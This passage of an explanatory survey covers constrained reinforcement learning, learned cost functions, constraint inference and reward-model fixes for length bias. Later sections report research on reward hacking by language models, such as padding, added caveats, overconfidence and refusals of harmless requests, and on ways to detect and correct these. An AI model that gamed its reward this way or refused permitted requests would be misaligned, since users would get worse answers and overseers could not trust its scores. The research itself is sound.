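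The original method used a smooth function, tanh, to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1. The 2025 researchers found that tanh made the multipliers react too slowly, so a multiplier stayed high long after the model had met its target. They used simple clipping instead. They also applied the method to a reward model based on a language model, whereas the original used several rule-based rewards. Both versions require a trusted score to find the proxy point, and a point measured for one reward model alone may shift when several are used together.

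A constraint also protects only the quantity it covers, so the brevity constraint in the earlier maths experiment didn't stop accuracy from collapsing.

### Tasks written as lists of limits

A designer can go further and describe most of the task with constraints. Roy and colleagues developed this approach in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), partly for video games. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the designer supplies indicator functions and thresholds. An indicator is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, so its average is the event's frequency. The delivery company could require the robot to spend at most 5% of its time in the lift and at most 1% with a low battery, and training would then find the weights.

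Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, set the reward to zero and train only on constraints, each with its own multiplier. Their robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from a random pose. At the last step, each hip joint had to be within 0.001 radians of its target and each knee within a millimetre. The body had to be level and could not touch the floor, the robot could not fall, and its hips could not swing faster than 2 radians per second. The constraints did not otherwise specify how the robot should move.

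The robot learned to stand up in simulation, and the same policy worked on the real machine without further training. Policies trained on five hand-made rewards all failed to reach the target pose. This is good evidence that constraints can work where obvious rewards don't, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints. The hand-made rewards had only a pose term and a penalty for falling, and the researchers don't claim that every reward would fail.

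Without a reward, all policies that meet every constraint are equally good, so training doesn't push the robot to stand up more smoothly than the limits require. Setting the limit on the chance of falling to zero also causes a problem. The chance can't go below zero, so the multiplier on that constraint can increase but never decrease, and one early fall can permanently raise the weight on avoiding falls.

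### Removing actions before they cause harm

A *shield* is software that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. It can protect the agent starting with the first training step, while an agent that learns from penalties may have to cause harm before learning to avoid it.

A good shield must also block actions that make later harm unavoidable. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop, so a shield that brakes only when a person is half a metre away reacts too late. The shield has to start braking when the person is 2 metres away, or prevent the robot from going so fast near people.

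The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. Massiani and colleagues use a "fenced" version of their cliff grid, which removes every move over the edge. They can build it easily because they know the grid. In a real environment, the designer often doesn't know which states are viable, which is one reason the researchers use penalties.

A wrong model can make a shield fail without warning. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only half the expected rate, it needs 4 metres to stop. The shield still starts braking 2 metres from the person, so the robot hits them at 1.4 metres per second. A designer who assumes a wet floor everywhere avoids this but slows the robot on dry days. Simple limits on the commands are easier to guarantee. Ni and colleagues suggest a final network layer whose output always stays within the permitted range.

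### Ending the reward after a violation

Termination removes future reward instead of removing actions. The robot can still break a rule, but it then risks losing everything it would have earned afterwards. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, use this approach to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. They build on an existing method called Constraints as Terminations. At each step, the probability of ending the reward stream is

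$$\delta_t = \max_i \; p_i^{\max}\, \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\right).$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running estimate of the largest excess seen in training. The designer sets $p_i^{\max}$, the maximum termination probability for that limit. In practice, the software multiplies the current reward and all later ones by $1 - \delta_t$, so the episode doesn't have to stop.

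The researchers set $p_i^{\max}$ to 1 for hard limits, such as tipping over by more than 90 degrees or hitting the ground with anything except a foot. For soft limits, such as a maximum speed of 0.25 metres per second, $p_i^{\max}$ rises to 0.25 during training. Suppose the rest of a run, including the current step, is worth 100 in reward. The worst soft violation lowers the expected reward by 25, so it is worthwhile only if it earns more than 33 in extra reward. A slight violation with a termination probability of 1% is worthwhile if it earns just over 1. Soft limits are therefore strong preferences, and the researchers expect some violations even from a well-trained robot.

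If the designer doubles every reward, the reward lost to termination also doubles, so the balance stays the same, unlike with a fixed penalty. But termination has less effect when little reward remains. If the rest of the run is worth only 4, the worst soft violation reduces the total reward by 1. Breaking several limits together also loses no more reward than the worst violation alone, because the formula takes the maximum.

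Termination can interfere badly with ordinary penalties. Suppose each remaining step earns 1 for the task and loses 3 for power use, for a total of $1 - 3 = -2$. A violation with a termination probability of 0.5 halves this to −1, so breaking the rule improves the return. If the remaining return is positive, a violation still lowers it, but also reduces the penalty for using extra power during the violation. This is a particular problem for robots, because the violent movements that break speed and force limits also use the most power.

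The remedy is to make every reward term zero or more. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues replace a penalty on power use $\psi$ with a bonus of $e^{-\psi/\mu}$, where $\mu$ is a constant. With $\psi = 3$ and $\mu = 3$, the reward for the step is $1 + 0.37 = 1.37$. A violation that halves it leaves 0.68, so breaking the rule now always reduces the reward for that step.

Once power use is already high, the bonus barely discourages further increases. Raising power use from 30 to 33 would have lowered the reward by 3 under the penalty, but lowers it by only 0.00003 under the bonus. Separate limits on force and speed therefore become more important. Positive rewards can also encourage a robot to delay finishing if success ends the episode. That isn't a problem here, because the target stays in place for the whole episode.

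In simulated lunar gravity, the trained robot placed its hand within 3.22 centimetres of the target on average. It broke no hard limits and spent up to ten times less time breaking soft ones than a robot trained without constraints. These results come from simulation only, and the researchers note that contact with real lunar soil is hard to model exactly.

### Rare disasters and impossible limits

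Like any limit on average cost, the company's limit of 0.3 permits rare disasters. A robot could do no harm on 999 trips and cause harm of 300 on the thousandth.

Several methods replace the limit on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF: HC-RLHF, which requires a safety guarantee with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a 2024 method that gives each run its own budget. The method tracks the cost so far and applies no penalty until the run exceeds its budget, then penalizes all the accumulated cost at once. With a budget of 10 and a weight of 2, a run that reaches a cost of 11 loses 22 units of reward in a single step. This sudden jump can be difficult for the agent's value estimates to fit, and a large enough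 reward can still outweigh the penalty.

A limit may also be impossible to meet. If every route has an expected cost of at least 0.4, no policy satisfies a limit of 0.3. A Lagrangian method then keeps raising the multiplier until the reward hardly matters, and the robot takes the least harmful route however slow it is. The company may want this in an emergency, but with a fixed penalty the robot would still trade off speed against harm. Capping the multiplier stops its growth but doesn't make the limit achievable.

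Limits that are only just achievable are also a problem. Yu and colleagues' bound on violations requires that some policy stay below the limit by a margin, and the bound weakens as that margin shrinks. All these guarantees apply to the cost as the software measures it, so if the cost function is wrong, the robot can do harm while staying within the limit.

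## How do learned cost functions fail?

A learned cost function underestimates the harm of some plans. A robot that searches for high-reward plans within a cost limit tends to find these plans, just as optimising hard against a reward model finds responses that the model overrates.

Suppose the delivery robot can choose among 100 plans that save a lot of time. Each has a true cost of 1 and the company's limit is 0.5, so none should pass. The errors in the cost estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. A plan passes if its estimate is at least 0.5 too low, which has a probability of about 4.8%. The chance that at least one of the 100 passes is $1 - 0.952^{100}$, or about 99%, compared with 39% if there were only 10 such plans. If any plan passes, the robot carries out one with twice the permitted cost, even though its estimated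 cost is within the limit. A larger Lagrange multiplier doesn't help, because the penalty applies only when the estimated cost exceeds the limit.

The same errors do less harm when they affect safe plans. Of 100 plans with a true cost of 0, about five look too costly, but the robot can use one of the other 95.

### Inferring a constraint from what people avoid

Designers can learn costs from demonstrations as well as from comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as known and infers a constraint that would explain why the expert accepted less reward than was available.

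Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people choose a trajectory $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is its total reward. Forbidding some trajectories makes the remaining ones more likely. Under a constraint $C$, the probability of a set of demonstrations $D$ is

$$P(D \mid C) = \prod_{\xi \in D} \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\text{allowed } \xi} e^{R(\xi)}.$$

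The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so the most likely constraint is the one that makes $Z(C)$ smallest without forbidding any demonstration in $D$. This constraint rules out high-reward behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

For example, suppose a human courier can go through the lobby for a reward of 2, the corridor for 1 or the basement for 0, and takes the corridor on all five recorded trips.

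| Constraint | Chance of the corridor on one trip | Chance of all five trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.09% |
| No basement | 27% | 0.14% |
| No lobby | 73% | 21% |
| No lobby or basement | 100% | 100% |

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds constraints one at a time, starting with the one that raises the likelihood most, here the ban on the lobby. But the likelihood is highest when the constraints forbid everything the courier didn't do. The courier may have avoided the basement because it is forbidden or because it is useless, and five trips are too few to tell which. A courier with no restrictions would avoid the lobby on all five trips only 0.4% of the time, but the basement 62% of the time. The designer therefore has to stop the algorithm before it adds constraints with weak evidence.

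The method can also miss a real rule. The algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so one careless trip through the lobby prevents it from learning the ban. The known reward must also be right. If the lobby's revolving door slows down anybody with a trolley and the reward doesn't account for this, the algorithm will wrongly infer a ban. In one experiment, Scobee and Sastry reduced this risk by learning the reward from people walking through an empty space, then inferring an obstacle from later walks.

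### Learning a cost function by repeated comparison

Listing every possible route is impractical in a large environment, so later methods train a cost function $c$ instead. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, start with a guess at $c$ and train a policy to earn as much reward as possible without exceeding the expert's cost. They then change $c$ so that it charges more for what the trained policies do and less for what the expert does, train a new policy, and repeat. The procedure approximately solves

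$$\max_{c}\; \max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under $\pi$.

The researchers prove that at least one of the cost functions the procedure finds along the way leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and has a true cost at most slightly higher. The proof assumes that the true cost function is among the candidates, but the procedure doesn't have to find it. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, the procedure recovered a speed limit and a boundary line, though the researchers had made this easier by letting the learned cost depend only on the robot's speed or its position.

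### Why one task isn't enough

That guarantee covers only the task in the demonstrations. In the earlier example, the robot takes the short cut with probability $x$ and brushes past people with probability $y$. If the company's rule is $y \le 0.2$, an expert who maximises minutes saved, $x + 0.2y$, will choose $x = 1$ and $y = 0.2$. Two other rules would lead to the same choice. The company then gives the robot a new task, collecting post along the corridor, with a reward of $-x + 0.2y$.

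| Learned rule | Best policy for parcels | Best policy for post |
|---|---|---|
| $y \le 0.2$ (true) | (1, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) |
| $x + y \le 1.2$ | (1, 0.2) | (0, 1) |
| $y \le 0.2x$ | (1, 0.2) | (0, 0) |

All three rules fit the parcel expert's behavior perfectly. On the post round, however, $x + y \le 1.2$ lets the robot brush past everybody, while $y \le 0.2x$ forbids it to brush past anyone. An expert demonstration of the post round would show which rule is correct, because only the line $y = 0.2$ passes through both (1, 0.2) and (0, 0.2).

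*Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2025) calls constraint inference ill-posed for this reason. One response is to estimate the set of all cost functions that fit, as *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does. The accuracy of that set depends on how well the learner knows the environment and the expert's policy.

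Demonstrations from more tasks narrow the set of cost functions that fit. Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the cost can be identified, but it requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. A grid with 100 squares and four moves would need 400 policies, and the constraint would have to keep each expert from earning a higher reward. Even then, potential-based terms that add nothing to any policy's expected cost could not be detected, though they would be harmless.

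They also give a more practical guarantee for new tasks from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. With enough tasks, the learned constraint keeps the true cost close to the experts' on average. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many tasks. Because the guarantee covers only the average, an individual task can still be dangerous.

Their maze experiment shows how much training on several tasks can help. A simulated robot could walk through walls but incurred a cost for doing so, and the learner had to infer where the walls were from experts heading for ten different goals. In the printed maps, a network trained on one task marked 15 of the 64 free squares as walls, including 7 of the 10 goals. Training ten networks separately and averaging them gave 16 false walls, and taking the maximum gave 33. One network trained on all ten tasks reproduced the map exactly.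 These results depend on the confidence level at which the researchers counted a square as a wall.

None of these networks missed a wall. Kim and colleagues explain why the errors go in this direction. Training usually encourages a policy to keep some randomness, so the policy visits every reachable state now and then. The cost function can then separate the policy from the expert by assigning a cost to every state the expert didn't visit.

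### Staying within demonstrated behaviour

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids estimating a cost function. Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so a mixture of policies that meet a cost limit also meets it. The algorithm therefore defines the safe set as all mixtures of the occupancy measures (or averages of chosen features) of demonstrations known to be safe. It then uses ordinary constrained reinforcement learning to find the best policy in that set. The designer doesn't need to know the experts' rewards or the number of constraints.

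With this method, an error in a plan's estimated cost can't make the plan pass, although errors in the occupancy measures can still matter. However, the method is too cautious. Suppose the demonstrations of the delivery robot are at (1, 0.2), (0, 0.2) and (0, 0). The safe set is the triangle between them. It excludes (1, 0), where the robot takes the short cut and always waits, even though this is the best policy and harms nobody. If the company knew the true reward, $x - 0.5y$, the robot could get at most 0.9 in the triangle, compared with 1.0 at (1, 0).

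Kim and colleagues object that a robot limited to replaying old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Their method can generalise further, but it relies on a suitable set of candidate cost functions. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) also omits the cost function. It limits the KL divergence between the expert's policy and the learned one, which makes the expert a reference policy.

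### Can an additive correction replace the constraint?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning has three nested problems: choosing a cost function, a multiplier and a policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the multiplier is necessary. They subtract the learned cost directly from the reward and solve

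$$\max_{c}\; \min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,\, r - c) - J(\pi,\, r - c).$$

They prove that this has the same optimal value as the three-level problem if the candidate cost functions form a *convex cone*, which here means that multiplying any candidate by a nonnegative number gives another candidate. The learned cost can then absorb the multiplier. A network whose output must lie between 0 and 1 doesn't qualify, because doubling its cost might take it out of range. They also show that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning solves the problem if the set of policies is compact and all candidate rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same fixed features.

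The researchers compared the two approaches on five simulated robots from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), with five runs each. Most of the constraints restricted where the robot could go. They measured how often an episode broke a constraint and how much reward the robot earned before the first violation. A simple additive version had fewer violations than the established Lagrangian method on most summary statistics. An improved version also earned significantly more reward. Most of the improvement came from pushing the learned cost towards zero on the expert's behaviour.

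Earlier additive methods had failed when the demonstrations included violations. The improved version kept violations near zero when 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories were unsafe, as did the Lagrangian method. The results varied widely between runs, and the two approaches used different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show that additive learning is always better.

The learned cost also needs rescaling for a new task. In the earlier lobby example, a lobby trip earns 1 and the detour earns 0.6. If an expert uses the lobby on half the trips, the additive method can explain this with a penalty of 0.4 per lobby trip, which makes the routes equally good. In the second building, where the detour earns 0.9, the same penalty would keep the robot out of the lobby altogether. If the 0.4 is instead treated as a cost whose total can't exceed the expert's total of 2, the robot can again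 use the lobby on half the trips. The multiplier becomes 0.25, which reduces the effective penalty to 0.1. Hugessen and colleagues recommend learning the cost additively and then applying it structurally in this way.

Researchers disagree about how much the simplification loses. Hugessen and colleagues say the learned constraint transfers just as well after rescaling. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that learned rewards transfer efficiently only if safety is modelled explicitly. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Yue, Wang and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off between lower complexity and better generalisation.

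### Costs learned from judgements

Learning a cost function from comparisons requires no expert demonstrations, but it can underestimate severe harm. Li and colleagues point out that costs in safe reinforcement learning are often heavy-tailed, because one accident leads to others, while the Bradley-Terry model tends to produce a more symmetric distribution. The learned cost function can therefore get the average cost wrong even if it ranks every trajectory correctly.

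Suppose a policy makes ten trips, nine with a true cost of 0 and one with a cost of 10, and the limit is 0.5. The average cost is 1, so the policy is unsafe. A learned cost model with its limit at zero might score the safe trips at −1 and the bad one at 3. This classifies all ten trips correctly, but the average score is −0.6, so the policy passes.

Li and colleagues add a *dead zone*, which trains the model to score unsafe trajectories above some $\delta > 0$ instead of just above zero. With $\delta = 5$, the bad trip has to score 8 to get the same training loss that it had at 3. The average is then −0.1, so the policy still passes. With $\delta = 7$, the average is 0.1 and the policy fails, as it should. They prove that the dead zone makes the upper tail heavier, but the tail may still not match the true one. If $\delta$ is too small, unsafe policies can still pass, and if it is too large,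 safe policies are rejected.

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) learns a cost function for language models from comparisons and safety labels. It requires the average cost to be at most zero, so harmless responses, which have negative costs, can offset harmful ones. If harmless responses score −1 and harmful ones score 4, a model that gives harmful responses 20% of the time has an average cost of zero and meets the limit.

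Enforcing the limit more strongly also makes harmful responses with wrongly low cost scores more common relative to those scored correctly. Suppose two harmful responses are equally likely at first and earn the same reward, but the cost model scores one at 4 and the other, wrongly, at −1. With a KL weight of 1 and a cost multiplier of 1, the best policy gives the wrongly scored response 148 times as often as the other. With a multiplier of 2, it does so about 22,000 times as often. Training removes harmful responses that the cost model scores correctly, so the ones that remain are those it scores too low. Safe RLHF's successors, HC-RLHF and RAD, use stricter limits, but these alone don't correct wrong scores.

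### Learning without unsafe examples

Designers may have no recordings of unsafe behavior to learn from, and may not want to make any. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) generate examples of likely violations from safe demonstrations. They learn a model of the robot's movement from these demonstrations, then use it to simulate small changes that would have earned more reward. If the expert was acting optimally, some constraint must have ruled out those changes, so the method treats them as violations.

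If a courier always passes people at 0.8 metres when passing closer would save time, then 0.8 metres is probably the minimum distance allowed. If the courier stays three metres away in a wide hall, where passing closer would save nothing, we can infer little from the distance. In simulations, the method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed data. It requires expert behaviour that is at least locally optimal, so if the courier hadn't noticed a faster and equally safe route, the method would treat that route as forbidden.

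Other methods learn the probability $\phi$ that a step belongs with the expert's behaviour, multiply these probabilities along a trajectory, and weight the result by $e^{R(\xi)}$. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, argue that this can be both too strict and too lax. A trajectory of 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe scores only 37%. But a single step with $\phi = 0.5$ only halves a trajectory's weight, which an extra reward of about 0.7 offsets. They instead judge each step separately and discourage the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than the most similar demonstrated one.

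A learned *barrier function* $h$ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. From every state $s$, there must be an action leading to some $s'$ with

$$h(s') - h(s) \ge -\alpha(h(s)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, a robot at $h = 1$ can go no lower than 0.5 on the next step and 0.25 on the one after, so it slows down as it nears the boundary and never crosses it.

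The guarantee depends on how accurately $h$ separates safe states from unsafe ones. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) trains $h$ by treating all the expert's states as safe and all the learner's states as unsafe. It reports fewer collisions in navigation but calls these labels a simplifying assumption. As the learner improves, more of its states are safe, but training still pushes $h$ below zero there. If the expert once passed dangerously close to somebody, the barrier may also permit the learner to do so.

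### Missed hazards and needless prohibitions

A designer can miss fewer hazards by setting a stricter limit on the estimates. The table uses the opening example again, where 100 harmful plans each have a true cost of 1 and safe plans have a true cost of 0.

| Limit on the estimate | At least one harmful plan passes | A given safe plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 37% |
| −0.1 | 1% | 63% |

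Losing 37% of the safe plans matters little if the others are nearly as good, but it matters a lot if only one safe plan can complete the task. The stricter limit also protects less as the robot considers more plans. If it considers 10,000 harmful plans instead of 100, at least one is almost certain to pass at a limit of 0.1, and the chance is still 71% at −0.1.

If a cost function misses a hazard, the robot will go where the hazard is, so the company finds out, though perhaps only after someone gets hurt. A needless prohibition is harder to discover because the robot avoids the states that would show it is unnecessary. The prohibition can last indefinitely unless someone demonstrates the forbidden behaviour or tests it in simulation.

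## What changes when knowledge is built into the form of the reward function?

A designer who thinks a reward model is relying on the wrong thing can discourage this by adding a term to the training loss, called a *regulariser*, or make it impossible by removing an input or restricting the form of the function. The difference matters most when the data and the designer's knowledge disagree.

### Priors that data can and cannot override

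Bayes' rule gives the probability of a reward function $f$ after seeing data $D$:

$$P(f \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(D)}.$$

Suppose a designer puts the odds at a million to one against length making an answer better. If each new comparison is 10% more likely when length matters than when it doesn't, 145 comparisons make the odds even. But if the designer sets the prior probability $P(f)$ to zero for every function that uses length, the posterior probability of those functions stays at zero whatever the data.

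Now suppose that length makes no difference to quality, but hurried annotators tend to pick the longer answer. Each of $n$ comparisons gives a noisy measurement $w_i$ of the weight on length, and the measurements average 0.5. With a penalty of strength 10, training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i - w)^2 + 10\,w^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = \frac{0.5\,n}{n+10}.$$

The penalty has the same effect as ten extra measurements of zero, so the weight rises from 0.45 after 100 comparisons to 0.4995 after 10,000. The designer would need a penalty of strength 90,000 to hold the weight at 0.05 after 10,000 comparisons. More data reduces random error, but not a bias that the annotators share.

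Many training programs average the loss over the data instead of summing it, so a fixed penalty doesn't weaken as the dataset grows. With a penalty strength of 0.1, for example, the weight stays at 0.45 for any amount of data. But the penalty also permanently shrinks correct weights.

If the designer removes length from the model's inputs, its weight is 0, which is correct here. But suppose the task is tutoring, where fuller explanations help, and the true weight is 0.3. With unbiased annotators, the sum with a penalty of 10 gives a weight of 0.27 after 100 comparisons and almost exactly 0.3 after 10,000. The model without length stays at 0. Capping the weight at 0.1 is a compromise. The weight ends at 0.1 in both cases, which is closer to the true weight than 0.5 in the first case and closer than 0 in the second.

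### The same choice in physical models

Engineers make a similar choice when they train networks to predict how materials behave. *AI Meets Plasticity* (Bakhshan, Farshbaf and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models of permanent deformation, distinguishes physics-informed networks from physics-encoded ones. Training typically penalizes a physics-informed network for breaking a physical law, while the architecture of a physics-encoded network enforces the law. Chen and Zhang describe one way to enforce it, a projection that moves every prediction to a point where the constraints hold.

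Enforcing constraints exactly doesn't always improve predictions. In *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017) trained a network to locate a person's joints in three dimensions from one photograph. Penalties for impossible poses worked better than hard constraints and needed far less computation. They attribute the weaker performance of hard constraints to their optimiser, which replaced the constraints with linear approximations that could duplicate or slightly contradict one another.

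Hard limits worked better than penalties in *HardCoRe-NAS* (Nayman, Aflalo and colleagues, 2021), which searches for image-recognition networks fast enough for a given device. Penalties on running time didn't meet the limit exactly, but restricting the search to networks within the limit did. The researchers had a formula that predicted running time closely, whereas designers rarely have one that accurate for what people want.

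An architecture can also fail to enforce what its designer intended. d'Avila Garcez and Odense give the example of convolutional networks. Engineers designed these to give the same output wherever an object appears in an image, but most do so only approximately.

### When another feature takes over

Removing length from a reward model leaves the other features that correlate with it. Suppose length and the number of bullet points have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data, and only length influenced the annotators. With both features measured in standard deviations, the weight on length is 0.5. If the designer removes length and refits the model by least squares, the weight on bullet points becomes $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The model then gives higher scores to answers with more bullet points, which are usually longer.

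If the designer instead subtracts length's contribution and leaves the other weights alone, training can still push other features in a new direction. Suppose a reward model gives positive weight to both length and confident wording, while the two have a correlation of −0.5 in the reference policy's answers because caveats add length. If both features are normally distributed and $\beta = 1$, the reweighting formula for the KL penalty implies that training moves the average of each feature by its own weight minus half the other feature's weight.

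| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.375 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.125 | +0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.625 | +0.50 |

The reward for length had been hiding the reward for confidence. Removing the length reward makes the model more confident, and penalizing length doubles the increase.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in a real model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a learned reward minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each penalty level. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its score on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With no penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels,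 so the penalty caused the change. The experiment tested only one small model and one reward model, and it used a penalty instead of removing an input. The middle row of the table shows why removal could have a similar effect.

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of stored responses, which can miss the problem because the set may include few of the short, overconfident answers that the newly trained model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on such a set, even one that uses the true reward, can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias to another feature. They recommend optimising at least two starting policies against the corrected reward, then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and flattery of the resulting responses. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough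 evidence to establish success, though this doesn't mean that the corrections failed.

### Separating length from quality

An influential early attempt to take length out of a reward model was *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Its reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, calculated from the same internal representation. Training fits their sum to people's choices, so the length output can account for the annotators' preference for longer answers. An extra loss term pushes the two outputs apart:

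$$\big|\rho(r_Q, L)\big| - \rho(r_L, L),$$

where $r_Q$ and $r_L$ are the outputs, $L$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch of training data. Another term discourages the outputs from using the same direction in the representation. The designer then discards the length output and trains the language model on quality alone. The method is therefore additive while the reward model is learning and structural afterwards.

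The correlation between the quality output and length was only −0.03 on test data, but the accuracy figures show that some of the preference for length remained.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer response | Accuracy when people chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, quality output | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the quality output favours the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. This is consistent with the quality output's low correlation with length, because that correlation is measured across responses to many different prompts, while the two responses in each pair answer the same prompt.

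At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 still rated the language models trained on the quality output above those trained on the ordinary reward, even when the ordinary reward had a length penalty, reward clipping and a larger tuning budget. Eight students who compared responses of similar length also preferred ODIN's. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed.

Later work questions whether zero correlation with length is the right goal. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), Bu and colleagues found in 2025 that existing ways of separating out length often overcorrect and hurt performance. The paper instead aims to stop length from affecting the score when correctness is the same, and tests this with short and padded answers to school maths problems. It removes a direction associated with the bias from the reward model's internal representation, and reports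 that this reduced the bias without lowering ordinary accuracy.

A correction also needs to match the form of the bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that earlier methods either didn't describe the relation between length and unearned reward or assumed it was a straight line. Its method trains a small model to fit the curve, which improved results on several benchmarks. Suppose padding adds 1 point of unearned reward for the first 200 extra words and nothing after that. A straight-line correction of 1 point per 200 words would take 3 points from an answer with 600 extra words, when only 1 was unearned.

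A soft approach can also work. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a regulariser to the reward model's training to weaken the model's dependence on length. Stronger regularisation made the model rank shorter responses higher, and the method outperformed an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. All these methods require someone to know that length is a problem. In slides for a 2025 conference, researchers at Google DeepMind contrast ODIN with their own method, which generates extra training data to make the reward model ignore irrelevant features, not just a single known one.

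### Dropping, subtracting or limiting the exploited part

Developers sometimes discover reward hacking only after training. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out what the model learned to pursue and then correct it. The method needs responses from the model before and after training, but not the original reward model.

The first step reconstructs the reward. If training followed the KL-penalised objective, a response that became much more common must have had a high reward. The researchers train a network to pick out the new model's response from a set that also contains four of the old model's responses to the same prompt. The network's score for each response is the reconstructed reward. In tests on five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and original rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89.

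The second step splits this score into a sum of many small contributions, each from a feature that a person can inspect. The method marks a feature as exploited if, on known examples of hacking, it raises the reward and its contribution is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. For models that wrote too much, it marked 22 features, which covered elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. The reconstructed reward is $R_{\text{clean}} + R_{\text{hack}}$, where $R_{\text{hack}}$ comes from the marked features.

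The researchers compared four corrections. The first drops $R_{\text{hack}}$ and trains on $R_{\text{clean}}$. The second trains on $R_{\text{clean}} - \eta R_{\text{hack}}$, so exploiting a marked feature lowers the reward. The third maximises $R_{\text{clean}}$ while holding the average of $R_{\text{hack}}$ below a limit, typically 10–20% of its original level. The fourth samples several responses from the hacked model, keeps the best ones with low $R_{\text{hack}}$, and trains the model to imitate them.

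| Training | Gold score | Proxy minus gold | Win rate at equal length | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% |
| Drop | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
| Subtract | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| Constrain | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% |
| Imitate filtered responses | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8% | 11.5% |

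Subtracting and constraining gave nearly the same results, and both did better than dropping. This is probably because the correction starts from the hacked model and penalises divergence from it, so removing the reward for a behaviour doesn't remove the behaviour. Suppose the hacked model gives a padded answer nine times as often as an equally good concise one. Dropping $R_{\text{hack}}$ makes their rewards equal, so the best policy keeps the 9-to-1 ratio. If subtraction instead makes the padded answer's reward 3 points lower than the concise one's, and the KL weight is 1, the ratio falls to $9e^{-3}$, or about 0.45.

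Subtraction risks discouraging caveats and refusals even when they are appropriate. Here, however, the model refused 91.2% of harmful requests after subtraction, up slightly from 89.8%. The researchers rank imitation last overall, although it had the highest win rate and takes about half the computation.

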